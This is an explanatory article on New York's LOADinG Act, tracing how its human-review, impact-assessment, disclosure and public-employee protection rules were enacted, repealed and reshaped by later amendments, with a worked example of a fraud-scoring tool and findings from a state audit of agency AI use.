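# New York's LOADinG Act: rules for automated decision-making in state government

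## How the Act was drafted, passed and rewritten

The LOADinG (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) Act is a New York State law on how public bodies use automated systems and artificial intelligence. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblyman Steven Otis sponsored it. The legislature passed it in June 2024, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 21 December 2024.

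Three later laws have replaced most of what Hochul signed. Under the version in force in December 2026, state agencies must publish a yearly list of the software that makes or largely automates their decisions about hiring, pay, discipline and similar matters. Local governments, school districts and public universities must do the same "to the extent feasible". The state Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) must keep a public inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use. Almost no public employer in the state may use an AI system to displace its employees or take over their existing duties, though the main clause that establishes this rule expires on 1 July 2028.

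The December 2024 text of the Act required human review of automated decisions and required agencies to test systems for bias before using them. The legislature repealed those rules before they took effect, brought back a version of them in 2025, and then repealed that too, so the Act now requires neither. Press reports often describe one of the repealed versions as current law, so it helps to distinguish the four enactments.

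| Enactment | Signed | Bill | Chapter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | 21 December 2024 | S7543-B/A9430-B | 674 of 2024 | Required human review, impact assessments and disclosure; barred state agencies from displacing employees with automated systems |
| First amendment | 14 February 2025 | S822/A433 | 96 of 2025 | Repealed review and assessments; added an AI inventory and lists of employment tools; kept most employee protections |
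| Expansion act | 19 December 2025 | S7599-C/A8295-D | 711 of 2025 | Restored assessments, now for local government too; extended employee protections to schools and public universities |
| Second amendment | 13 February 2026 | S8831/A9487 | 86 of 2026 | Repealed assessments again; extended employee protections to local government |

### Why Gonzalez wanted it

Gonzalez set out her case for the bill in the Albany *Times Union* in October 2024, while it awaited Hochul's signature. She wrote the article, *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly*, with Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, a labor federation. They argued that automated systems already had a part in government decisions "from SNAP benefits to taxes" (SNAP is the federal food assistance program), and that these systems deserved closer scrutiny because many had problems with bias, privacy and security.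 They also wanted to protect the role of trained workers in those decisions.

They gave two examples of what can go wrong. The first was the systems from the consultancy Deloitte that twenty-five states relied on to run Medicaid or other benefits. States had found errors that wrongly denied or cancelled people's benefits and took years and millions of dollars to fix. The second was COMPAS, software used since 2009 to predict whether a criminal defendant will offend again. The news organization ProPublica found it racially biased in 2016, and research in 2018 found it no more accurate than a layperson.

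The article did not link either failure to a New York agency, and the 2024 Act would have covered such cases only in part. The Act excluded the judiciary, so it did not apply to a court that relied on a COMPAS score. Its definition of a public assistance benefit left out federal programs, even those the state administers, so only a broader clause on systems that affect a person's rights or welfare would have covered SNAP decisions.

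Supporters listed ways New York's agencies used automated systems, but no failures of those systems in the state. As Quinlan reported in *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI*, a spokesperson for Gonzalez said that state agencies already used automated systems for driver's licenses, tax reviews, public benefits and applications for low-income housing.

### Which software and which agencies

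The 2024 Act applied to any "automated decision-making system", which it defined broadly. Under the final print of the New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), the term covered software that used algorithms, computational models or AI techniques "to automate, support, or replace human decision-making". It expressly included programs that apply predefined rules, so the Act covered a twenty-year-old script that checks an application against an income limit as well as a machine-learning model.

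The exclusions covered calculators, spellcheckers, autocorrect, spreadsheets and electronic communications, along with tools for purely internal business such as ordering office supplies. They applied only if the software did not materially affect anyone's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or welfare. On a natural reading, a spreadsheet used to calculate someone's housing grant would not have been excluded.

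Former tax officials thought this went much too far. In *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations* (Williams, 2024), Argi O'Leary, a former deputy commissioner of the state tax department, said the definition would cover the "automated business rules" that the department used to process returns, issue refunds, choose taxpayers for audit and collect debts. She was not aware of any AI in use there. The department had run one predictive system since 2003 and credited it, along with other statistical programs and a team of fraud specialists, with stopping more than $400 million in incorrect refunds in 2013. Bill Comiskey, another former deputy commissioner, called the bill "overkill".

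Patrick Lyons, legislative director of the Public Employees Federation, a union of about 56,000 public workers, told Williams that a discrimination problem is easier to fix before a system goes into use than after. That also applies to fixed rules, which can discriminate without machine learning. But it doesn't address the complaint about cost, which was that a tax agency uses a great many such rules and would have had to assess them all.

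"State agency" covered state bodies of every kind, from departments and public authorities down to committees and individual officers, but not the legislature or the judiciary. The definition stayed the same in all three drafts and left out counties, cities and school districts. According to *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a brief from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law's employee protections, it was unclear whether the definition covered the two public university systems, SUNY (State University of New York) and CUNY (City University of New York).

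### Three drafts

The bill that Gonzalez introduced in the New York State Senate on 5 June 2023 was much stricter than the version Hochul signed. It prohibited agencies, and anyone acting for them, from using automated decision-making in any function that was related to the delivery of a public service or that affected a person's legal rights, unless a statute specifically authorized the use. An agency that wanted software to screen license renewals would have needed the legislature to pass a law, which is why the title refers to legislative oversight. The draft had no exclusions, so it arguably covered even a spreadsheet that helped an official make a decision. It would have taken effect thirty days after becoming law.

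On 31 January 2024 the New York State Senate reprinted the bill as Print A, which added the list of exclusions, delayed the main rules by a year, and required agencies to disclose the systems they already had. Print A also narrowed the ban to public assistance benefits, legal rights, and anything with a material impact on a person's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare. The narrowing was smaller than it looks, because the bill defined a public assistance benefit to include "any service or program within the control of the state". An agency still needed a statute to use a system in those areas.

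Print B, of 3 June 2024, dropped that requirement. An agency could now use an automated system in decisions about benefits or rights without the legislature's permission, as long as the system stayed under "meaningful human review". This meant that trained people who understood the system had to control the process and have the authority to change its decisions. Gonzalez and Cilento acknowledged in their October article that the act "does not require legislative oversight of automated decision-making tools". By then the act's title, which refers to legislative oversight, no longer matched its contents.

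Print B also changed the definition of an automated decision-making system. Print A had described systems that produce results "without meaningful human review and discretion". Print B cut the words "review and", probably to prevent an agency from arguing that a system under human review fell outside the definition and was therefore exempt from the Act's other duties.

Print B was also the first version to mention employees. It barred agencies from using automated systems to displace state workers or take over their current or future duties.

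### Through the two houses

LegiScan's *NY S07543* records the bill's path through the Senate. Gonzalez introduced it at the end of the 2023 session, and it went to the Rules Committee, where it stayed for the rest of the year. The bill carried over because New York's legislature sits in two-year terms. On 3 January 2024, the Senate referred it to the Committee on Internet and Technology. Gonzalez chaired that committee, as Koprowski (2024) noted in *Legislators Limit Use of AI in Automatic Renewal of Driver’s Licenses*.

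On 31 January the committee formally gave up the bill so that Gonzalez could change its text, and the Senate sent the new version straight back to the committee. The record calls this step "amend and recommit". On 12 February the committee voted 7 to 0 to "report" the bill, which means that it left the committee with a favorable recommendation and was placed on the Senate's calendar as number 403. A second report followed on 13 February. On 14 February the bill advanced to third reading, the last stage before a floor vote.

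The bill stayed there for more than fifteen weeks. On 3 June Gonzalez amended it on third reading, which let it keep its place in the queue. The Internet and Technology Committee had therefore voted unanimously for Print A, and it never voted on the human review standard or the employee protections, the two main features of the law that Hochul signed.

Otis introduced the companion bill in the New York State Assembly on 14 March 2024. The Committee on Science and Technology amended it and, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A09430*, reported it on 21 May to the Rules Committee, where its text was changed to match Print B. On 6 June, the Senate passed its version 61 to 0 and delivered it to the Assembly. Because both houses must pass the same bill, the Assembly substituted the Senate's version for Otis's identical bill and passed it 113 to 34 the same day.

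Governor Hochul signed the bill more than six months later, on 21 December. New York's legislature can wait until the end of the year to send a bill to the governor, and this one reached her on 19 December, according to Open States' *S 7543*.

### Chapter amendments

A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. Governors instead negotiate changes through chapter amendments, so called because New York numbers each year's new laws as chapters. The governor and legislative leaders agree on changes in private, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the changes as a second bill early in the next session. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hochul has amended roughly one in seven of the bills that reached her, about twice her predecessor's rate. Some of these deals replace nearly all of a bill's text. City & State (2025) reported that when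 Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act, a law on AI developers, she got legislators to accept what was essentially a new text based on a California statute.

So a law's official text may already be about to change on the day it is signed. Justin (2024), in *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI*, reported that agencies would have to assess their software regularly and publish the results, and ABC News' *New York state government to monitor its use of AI* gave a similar account. Both described the 2024 Act correctly. But Justin also quoted Hochul's approval statement, which said "changes were necessary", and the bill making those changes is dated 6 January 2025, sixteen days after the signing.

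That bill, the first amendment, met almost no resistance. PRIA's *New York S 822* lists votes of 21 to 0 in the Senate Rules Committee on 13 January and 60 to 1 on the Senate floor on 10 February. The Assembly passed it on 12 February, Hochul signed it on 14 February, and it took effect on 1 July 2025. According to the newsletter Byte Back, the amendment replaced human review and impact assessments with the AI inventory and the lists of employment tools. The New York State Assembly's *A00433 Summary* also lists section 1 of the 2024 Act, which gave the law its short title, among the repeals. In February 2025, Gonzalez's office described the measure as "previously known as the LOADinG Act" in the caption to the New York State Senate video *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez speaks* (2025). People still use the name, including Gonzalez.

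Hochul and the sponsor's memorandum explained the change differently. In the passage Justin quotes, Hochul refers to "clarifying the disclosures" and ensuring that AI does not affect workers' rights under existing union contracts. The 2024 Act already protected those rights, and "clarifying" understates the change, which repealed the review and assessment rules outright. The memorandum, filed with the first amendment, was more direct, at least in the Manhattan Institute's paraphrase: some provisions of the 2024 Act were unnecessarily burdensome, and the amendment would streamline them. The former tax officials had said much the same in November.

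Gonzalez said in *Loading Act’s author on New York’s AI agenda*, a March 2025 interview with City & State, that lawmakers "got a chapter version of that bill signed by the governor" and that she was "really proud" of it. She talked about the inventory, the employment tools and the labor protections, but did not mention the repeal, which she had sponsored herself. Her next bill is better evidence of what she still wanted.

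### The same cycle again

LegiScan's *NY S07599* shows that the expansion act went to the Internet and Technology Committee on 23 April 2025. The act restored impact assessments, in nearly the same words, and the definition of human review. The New York State Assembly's *A. 8295--D* (2025) applied them to any "government agency", a term that now included counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, SUNY and CUNY. The committee approved the bill 6 to 1 on 27 May. The Senate passed it 59 to 0 on 12 June, and the Assembly passed it 143 to 2 on 16 June. A year earlier, 34 Assembly members had voted against a bill that covered only state agencies.

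Gonzalez told QNS, in *Gonzalez advances landmark legislation on artificial intelligence oversight*, that the legislation was about safe and responsible use, "not about creating more red tape". She also said that New York had to act because Republicans in Congress were trying to impose a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation. NYSUT (2025), the state teachers' union, urged lawmakers to extend the job protections to staff in public schools, public colleges and local government.

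Hochul signed the expansion act on 19 December 2025, and the press again reported rules that would not last. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) described a measure requiring bodies from law enforcement to local school districts to disclose details of their AI use. The bill to rewrite the act appeared on 8 January 2026. According to PRIA's *New York S 8831*, the Senate passed this second amendment 55 to 1 on 21 January, the Assembly passed it the same day, and Hochul signed it on 13 February. The New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026) repealed the whole article on assessments, which was due to take effect on 19 December 2026, and extended the employee protections to local government.

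The Manhattan Institute quotes the sponsor's memorandum as calling this "a negotiated change to the underlying chapter", a phrase that doesn't explain why the change was made. The bill requires local governments and universities to list their employment tools only "to the extent feasible", which suggests that one reason was concern about what small local governments could manage.

The Manhattan Institute concludes that an accountability law became a job-protection law. This is mostly right about the outcome, since legislators twice gave up the review and assessment rules and twice extended the employee protections to more employers. But the first amendment also narrowed those protections from every automated decision-making system to only an "AI system", a term that excludes basic automation and software that follows fixed rules. The tax department's "automated business rules", which O'Leary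 expected the 2024 Act to cover, probably fall outside every part of the law now in force.

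## Human review and impact assessments

The 2024 Act's main duties for agencies were in sections 402 and 403 of the State Technology Law. Section 402 prohibited some uses of automated decision-making systems unless trained people controlled them. Section 403 required a written evaluation of each system's accuracy, bias and risks. The legislature repealed both sections before they took effect but re-enacted most of section 403 in 2025, so a third attempt would probably begin from the same text.

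Suppose the state Labor Department wants to buy a tool that gives every new unemployment claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. The tool holds payment on any claim that scores above 80 until an investigator has looked at it.

### When the 2024 Act required human review

The final print of the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023) required human review when an agency, or anyone acting for it, used an automated system in a function that met any of these tests:

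- it was related to the delivery of a public assistance benefit
- it would have a material impact on someone's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare
- it affected a right that a statute or the constitution provides

The definition of a public assistance benefit, on which the benefits test depends, lists "unemployment benefits" by name but excludes any federal program that the state administers. Unemployment insurance is partly state and partly federal. New York law sets the regular benefits and New York employers fund them through a tax, while the federal government sets standards and pays for administration. During the pandemic, Congress added wholly federal benefits that the states only paid out. The sensible reading is that the 2024 Act covered the regular benefits, since otherwise there was no reason to list them, and excluded the pandemic benefits. If the fraud tool screened both,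 the benefits test would have covered only part of its work.

This would rarely have mattered. Withholding a laid-off worker's income has a material impact on that person's welfare, and anyone who meets the legal conditions has a statutory right to the money. Neither test excludes federal programs. The department could have argued that general wording should not bring back what legislators had specifically taken out, but that argument looks weak because the exclusion applied only to the definition of a benefit.

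Section 402(2) applied the same tests to purchases. An agency could not authorize buying a system for such a function unless the system "is subject to continued and operational meaningful human review". Read literally, this requirement would rule out every new product, because nobody can operate a review of software the agency hasn't bought yet. Legislators probably meant that the agency had to arrange the review before signing the contract, which is also when it has the most power to make a vendor explain how the scores work.

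### What counted as human review

Reviewers had to be trained in using the system and understand its risks, limitations and functionality. They also needed the authority to approve, deny or modify any decision it made or recommended. A clerk who only confirmed the system's output would not have qualified, but an investigator would have if they could release a payment despite a score of 95 and knew which kinds of honest claim the tool tends to misjudge.

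The 2024 Act did not settle how much human reviewers had to check. Its definition of human review required control of "the automated decision-making process", so a department handling unemployment claims could have said that a supervisor who checks a weekly sample and can change the system's cutoff controls the process. But the definition also mentions "the decision under review", which suggests that someone must look at each claim. Insurance Journal (2024) used unemployment benefits as an example when Governor Hochul signed the Act. It wrote that a human would have to monitor the system consistently, which is closer to checking a weekly sample than to reviewing every claim.

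The Act also did not set a minimum time per case or require a record of how often reviewers overruled the system. An investigator who reviewed two hundred held claims a day and agreed with the tool on nearly all of them would formally have met the definition of human review. Claimants had no right to request a review.

### The impact assessment

Before using the tool, the Labor Department would have had to assess it or pay someone else to do so. The assessment only had to be "substantially completed". At least one person responsible for the human review had to sign it, so the assessment would bear a name, but the signer would be judging a system they helped to run.

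| Required content | What it would have meant for the fraud tool |
|---|---|
| Objectives | The frauds it looks for, such as stolen identities or undeclared wages |
| Ability to achieve them | How many held claims prove fraudulent, and how many frauds it misses |
| Algorithms, design and training data | The type of model and the past cases it learned from |
| Tests for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination | Error rates for different groups of claimants, with mitigations for any differences |
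| Security, privacy, safety and foreseeable misuse | Theft of claimants' data, or staff who treat a high score as proof |
| Use of personal data | How the department stores bank details and wage records, and what control claimants have |
| Notice | How claimants learn about the tool and their options, if the department tells them at all |

The training data deserves the most attention in a case like this. If past investigators looked harder at claims from certain neighborhoods, they found more fraud there, and a model trained on their cases will score those neighborhoods higher for fraud.

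The bias test listed thirteen characteristics, including race, sex, disability and lawful source of income, but not age, although older workers are an obvious group to check in an unemployment system. The general duty to test for "fairness" might have covered age. The list also referred to discrimination against "a consumer", a term that doesn't fit someone claiming a state benefit well. An agency can easily compare error rates only for characteristics it records, which probably rules out sexual orientation and gender identity for most programs.

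The department would have had to repeat the assessment at least every two years, and before any material change that "may change the outcome or effect" of the system. Each assessment also had to reach the governor and legislative leaders thirty days before implementation. This could have been a serious burden for a fraud tool, because fraudsters change their methods and a vendor might retrain the model every month in response. Each retraining changes which claims the tool holds, so the department would have had to argue that routine retraining is not "material" or run a model that was always out of date.

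The act also left unclear whether systems already in use needed an assessment. Section 403 applied to agencies "seeking to utilize or apply" a system, which seems to mean new systems. A separate rule required agencies to disclose whether they had assessed their existing systems, so the drafters seem to have expected that some had not.

### The duty to stop using a biased system

Under section 403(2), if an assessment found that a system "produces discriminatory or biased outcomes", the agency had to stop using both the system and any information from it. The 2024 Act did not define how much bias would trigger this requirement.

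Suppose the fraud tool wrongly holds 4% of honest claims from Black applicants and 3% of those from white applicants. The bias-testing rule required the department to outline ways to reduce such differences, which implies that it could keep the tool and fix it. But the rule that an agency stop using a system with biased outcomes had no exception for a system under repair. On a strict reading, the department would have had to switch the tool off at once. Few statistical tools would meet that standard, since almost all make slightly more errors for some groups than for others. On a loose reading, a difference the department was working to fix would not count as a biased outcome, which would let the department decide for itself when the rule applied.

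A numerical threshold would have helped, though choosing one is difficult. Under a rule of thumb in the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests, a test is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. The fraud tool easily meets that standard, because 96% of honest Black claimants and 97% of honest white claimants are paid without delay. Yet honest Black claimants are a third more likely to have a payment held (4% versus 3%).

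The stop rule also did not account for what would replace the tool. If investigators working without it wrongly held 6% of honest claims from Black applicants, switching it off would make things worse for the people the rule was meant to protect. The ban on using "any information produced" with the system might also have forced the department to drop fraud cases that began with a high score, even where investigators had since found solid evidence.

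Only a finding in the agency's own assessment could trigger the duty, so an agency that wanted to keep its tool had a reason to assess it less thoroughly. The 2024 Act named no regulator to check the assessments, set no penalty, and gave people no express right to sue. A claimant could probably have brought an Article 78 proceeding, New York's general procedure for challenging unlawful agency action, but would first have had to find out that the tool existed.

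### Whether New York was first

Connecticut required impact assessments for state agencies' AI systems before New York did, so Koprowski's July 2024 description of New York's bill as the first law of its kind in the United States is wrong on this point. The governor approved the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023) on 7 June 2023, two days after Gonzalez introduced her first draft of the New York bill. From 1 February 2024, the Connecticut act prohibited state agencies from implementing an AI system without an impact assessment, or if the agency head determined that the system would cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. It also required a yearly public inventory, which New York's 2024 Act did not.

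Connecticut's law avoided some of New York's drafting problems. Its standard was *unlawful* discrimination or disparate impact, so agencies could rely on existing law to decide how much bias to allow. A central department had to keep assessing systems after deployment. The judicial branch had parallel duties, whereas New York left its courts out. But the Connecticut law covered only AI, not software that applies fixed rules, and it left the details of assessments to a state policy office.

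Connecticut's law did not require human review or protect state workers, so New York may well have been the first state to adopt these provisions. In February 2025, Gonzalez's office used "first-of-its-kind" to describe the labor protections, in the caption to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez speaks before the passing*. That narrower claim fits the comparison with Connecticut better than Koprowski's does.

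### Two repeals

Sections 402 and 403 were due to take effect on 21 December 2025, a year after Hochul signed the 2024 Act. The first amendment removed them ten months before that date. *An act to amend the state technology law* (New York State Senate, 2025) struck the human review rules for both use and purchase, deleted the definitions of human review and public assistance benefit, and repealed section 403. It also moved the start date of the remaining provisions to 1 July 2025 and made the deletions take effect on the same day, so the rest of the article came into force without the review and assessment rules.

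The expansion act brought impact assessments back in a new Article 5 of the State Technology Law. The final S7599-C print, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the state technology law* (2025), applied them to every "government agency", a term that covered all kinds of state and local bodies, including police and fire districts. Unlike the 2024 Act, Article 5 did not expressly exclude the legislature and the courts, so it arguably covered them.

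Article 5 copied the contents of the assessment, the two-year renewal and the stop rule almost word for word, but it did not restore the rule that made human review a condition of using a system. It required an assessment for any tool "permitted under section five hundred two" with meaningful human review. In the 2024 Act, the equivalent cross-reference pointed to the section that set the human review condition. Section 502 of the expansion act only required agencies to publish a list of their tools and did not permit any. An agency could therefore have argued from the literal text that a tool with no human review was also exempt from the assessment. The Manhattan Institute describes human review as "partially restored", which overstates how much Article 5 restored.

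In other ways Article 5 was broader than the 2024 Act. It dropped the tests about benefits, welfare and rights, so a village that used software to rank permit applications would have needed the same assessment as the Labor Department with its fraud tool. But it excluded employment tools, which had their own disclosure rule, so the bias tests did not cover hiring software, a well-known source of discrimination complaints.

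The second amendment, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the state technology law* (2026), repealed Article 5 ten months before it was due to take effect on 19 December 2026, so neither set of rules ever bound an agency. Article 4 of the official code, in the New York State Senate's *Automated Employment Decision-making In State Government* (2026), now has only three sections, which cover definitions, disclosure of employment tools by state agencies, and disclosure of those tools by local bodies.

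### What governs human oversight now

A policy from the NYS Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), not the LOADinG Act, still requires state agencies to keep people in charge of AI decisions. ITS issued the first version, *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, on 8 January 2024, almost a year before Governor Hochul signed the 2024 Act.

That version's human review rule was in one respect stricter than the Act's. It required staff to make the final decision whenever the public was affected, and it banned "automated final decision systems." In the policy's fraud detection example, AI may flag a suspicious pattern for a person to act on, but it may not take action that affects the public without human oversight. The Labor Department's tool could therefore have sent a claim to an investigator, but it is doubtful whether it could have held payment automatically. Another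 example allows well-tested AI to automate processes with periodic audits, which is hard to reconcile with the ban.

Agencies also had to get their leadership's approval for each new AI system, carry out a risk assessment, and name an "information owner" to check the system's outputs periodically. The policy had no equivalent of the stop rule. It did not cover simple rule-based software and only encouraged public authorities to comply. ITS could grant an exception if an agency needed one "to support a business function", and could rewrite the policy at any time.

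Auditors for State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reviewed the policy and the use of AI at four agencies: the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the transportation department, the corrections department and the Office for the Aging. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2024, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. DiNapoli released the audit on 3 April 2025, seven weeks after Hochul signed the repeal of the human review rules.

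The state comptroller's office's account appears on a public-employment law blog, in NYPPL's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a* (2025). None of the four agencies had periodically reviewed its AI systems for accuracy and bias, and none had trained staff on those risks. The policy had two sentences on managing bias. ITS left risk assessments and human oversight to the agencies and had no way to check that they had done either.

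The individual cases show how oversight failed:

- **Corrections** used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls. The vendor explained how it limited bias, but the department did not measure the system's error rates, so it could not tell whether the vendor's efforts worked.
- **The Office for the Aging** gave older people a talking AI companion. The only human overseeing it was the person using it. Officials said that the vendor was responsible for accurate responses, but the contract did not say so.
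- **The DMV** exempted its facial recognition software from its own AI rules because it did not consider the software to be AI. It had not asked ITS, whose definition expressly includes computer vision.
- **Transportation** used a system that the vendor said contained no AI in that form. The auditors could not establish whether this was true.

In an op-ed, *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence [AI] systems* (2025), DiNapoli described another case, in which an agency had never tested the accuracy of the voice recognition it used to confirm people's identities.

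Four agencies out of roughly a hundred are too few to show how common these failures are. But the findings about ITS, which are more serious, apply to the whole state. The 2024 Act would have required the missing training and bias tests. But it had no regulator either, and an agency that can decide its facial recognition isn't AI could probably have decided that the Act did not apply.

The audit made seven recommendations, including better guidance from ITS and staff training. ITS replied that it was considering improvements and preparing training materials. A spokesperson told Government Technology that the state's first chief AI officer, Shreya Amin, was already building a stronger governance framework. The DMV generally disagreed with the findings but accepted the recommendations, while the other three agencies generally agreed. DiNapoli said he would propose a law requiring regular independent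 audits of agencies' AI.

*New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that ITS had already revised its policy in March 2025 in response to the auditors' findings. DiNapoli wrote that the revised policy required agencies to assess risks, assign a person to oversee any system that makes a decision affecting the public, check the system's performance and document the results. He called this positive but "not enough", because agencies still lacked specific procedures for testing accuracy and fairness.

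In April 2026 Hochul announced that the state would expand AI Pro, an assistant built on Google's Gemini, from a pilot with 1,200 people to its full workforce of more than 100,000. Sofi (2026) notes in *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* that pilot users had drafted memos and processed agency work with it. New York has standard contract clauses that stop AI vendors from training on state data and let the state demand independent audits, but Sofi found nothing in the public announcements to show whether those clauses apply to Google.

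ITS revised the policy again in June 2026. Zou reports that it dropped a provision under which certain agencies, including the Labor Department, would have had to carry out their risk assessments together with ITS. The Labor Department already uses Eightfold, an AI platform that matches job seekers with employers and whose maker faces a lawsuit over its screening practices. When Gonzalez asked about such risks at a budget hearing in February, ITS director Dru Rai said of the department: "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk." The department would now assess a fraud-scoring tool largely on its own, although anti-discrimination law would still apply to the results.

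## Public disclosure and the state AI inventory

The 2024 Act would have let the public read an agency's evaluation of its software. The version now in force requires only lists of employment tools and an inventory of AI systems, and neither has to cover how well a system works.

### What agencies would have published

Section 404 of the 2024 Act required agencies to post each impact assessment on their websites. In the New York State Senate's final print, only the copies for the governor and legislative leaders were due thirty days before a system was used, so an agency could have posted the public version after it started using the system.

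Agencies could redact the public version on two grounds. The first was that disclosure would seriously affect public health or safety, infringe someone's privacy, or significantly impair the agency's ability to protect its technology or operations. The second was that the system included technology for preventing, detecting or investigating fraud, security incidents or "other illegal activity"; in that case, the agency did not have to show that disclosure would do any harm.

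The Labor Department's hypothetical fraud tool clearly has such a purpose. The department could have redacted the signals the tool looks for, since knowing them would help a fraudster. It could probably also have redacted the tool's error rates for different groups of claimants, even though those would not help a fraudster. It would have had to publish an explanation of "the process" behind its decision to redact, but not its reasons. Legislative leaders would still have received the full assessment, because the redaction rules covered only the website version.

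### The report on existing systems

Section 3 of the 2024 Act separately required one-time reports to the legislature on systems already in use. Each agency had to describe its systems, name the vendors, and give the date it started using each one. It also had to explain what human judgment each system supported or replaced and summarize any impact assessments. Section 3 took effect when Hochul signed the Act, so the reports were due by 21 December 2025.

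The law's first amendment, *New York Assembly Bill A00433* (2025), repealed this duty by removing section 3. It also removed the law's short title. The repeal took effect on 1 July 2025, before any report was due. The reports would have covered older software such as the tax department's "automated business rules".

### Lists of employment tools

Since the act's first amendment, state agencies have had to list their automated employment decision-making tools on their websites by 30 December each year, starting in 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies*, an agency must describe each tool, say when it began using the tool, and summarize the tool's purpose and use. The agency doesn't have to name the vendor or publish test results.

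The first amendment also narrowed which software is covered. The 2024 Act included systems that "support" human decisions, but an employment tool must now "materially automate or replace" them. A program that summarizes résumés for a hiring manager probably falls outside this definition. A program that ranks applicants is harder to classify. If a manager interviews only the top ten of 500, the software has in practice rejected the other 490, so the agency should list it.

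The definition covers more than decisions about an agency's own staff. The Labor Department's job-matching platform, Eightfold, could therefore belong on the department's list if its recommendations effectively determine which job seekers outside employers consider.

Agencies don't have to send their lists to ITS or anyone else, so someone who wants to know how the state uses hiring software has to check each agency's website. A missing list is hard to interpret because an agency with no such tools doesn't have to publish anything.

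### What counts as an AI system

The inventory has a different scope. Section 103-e of the State Technology Law, which the first amendment added, requires ITS to post an inventory of state agencies' AI systems on the state's open data website every 30 December. Agencies must submit their information at least sixty days earlier, by 31 October.

The New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that may "directly impact the public". The definition includes machine learning, large language models, computer vision and generative AI. It excludes basic calculations, basic automation and software that follows prewritten "if this, then that" rules.

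A system directly impacts the public if it would control, materially affect or "meaningfully influence the outcome of" activities that affect people's safety, welfare or rights, which is broader than the word "directly" suggests. The examples include decisions about law enforcement, housing, hiring, health care, government benefits and child welfare. A model that sorts reports of child abuse for caseworkers would count even though the public never uses it, but an assistant that drafts routine internal memos would not.

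The table shows how these definitions would probably apply to five kinds of software at a state agency.

| Software | 2024 Act | Employment tool list | ITS inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that checks an application against an income limit | Covered | No | No |
| Machine-learning fraud score for unemployment claims | Covered | No | Yes, unless ITS withholds it |
| Fixed-rule filter that rejects job applicants without a required license | Covered | Probably | No |
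| AI model that rejects job applicants | Covered | Yes | Yes |
| AI assistant that drafts routine internal memos | Probably not covered | No | No |

The two duties also apply to different bodies. For employment tools, "state agency" includes public authorities, such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA). Section 103-e is in a different article of the law, whose definition, given in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2024), does not mention public authorities. The MTA must therefore list its hiring software but probably has no statutory duty to report its other AI systems to ITS.

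ITS may withhold information that would jeopardize the security of the state's technology or that is exempt from disclosure under New York's Freedom of Information Law. Those exemptions include trade secrets, personal privacy and some law enforcement records. Unlike the 2024 Act, section 103-e doesn't require a public explanation when information is withheld. ITS must send the inventory to the governor and legislative leaders, but the section doesn't specify whether their copy includes the withheld information.

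### What the expansion act added and the second amendment removed

The expansion act would have restored much of what the first amendment took away and extended it to local government. The New York State Senate (2025) print would have required government agencies to publish their impact assessments, with the same grounds for redaction as in 2024, and to list every automated decision-making tool they used outside employment. It would also have brought back the one-time report to the legislature and required ITS to keep another inventory, under a new section 103-f, that included software with fixed rules.

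The timetable for this additional inventory was impossible to meet. Section 103-f took effect when Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, and it required ITS to post the inventory eleven days later, on 30 December. Agencies had to submit their information sixty days before publication, so their deadline had passed before the section took effect.

The second amendment, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed all of these duties and left local bodies with a single, weaker one. Counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, SUNY, CUNY and community colleges must list their employment tools "to the extent feasible". The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by covered entities* applies that phrase both to publishing a list and to its contents. The section doesn't define "feasible" or name anyone to judge it, so a school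 district that finds the work too difficult can probably excuse itself.

The first local lists are due on 30 December 2026. The requirement expires on 1 July 2028, so there will be at most two rounds of local lists unless the legislature renews it. The requirements for state agencies' lists and the ITS inventory have no expiry date.

The New York State Senate's *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* still displays the expansion act's Article 5 with a note that it lasts until July 2028, although the second amendment repealed it. The contents page of the Senate's *State Technology Law* correctly ends at Article 4, so readers may need to check which articles are still in force.

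### The first inventory

ITS published the first inventory on 30 December 2025. It contained 19 systems from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies, according to Zou, who investigated it for the news site New York Focus in July 2026. The catalog entry for NY Open Data's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) describes a table of each system's agency, vendor, product, main AI capability and purpose, but mentions no column for error rates or risk assessments.

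Some of the entries are mundane. The Department of State uses Google Translate on its forms, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses AI to translate forms and verify documents. Others are more sensitive:

- The Office for the Aging listed its AI companions.
- The state's homeland security agency listed Dataminr, a threat monitor that critics say companies and police have used to watch protesters.
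- The Office for People With Developmental Disabilities listed software that detects distracted driving, which was at the center of a $4.25 million privacy settlement in 2025.
- The Labor Department listed Eightfold. It told Zou that it had completed a risk assessment, but not whether it was taking extra precautions because of the lawsuit over the platform.

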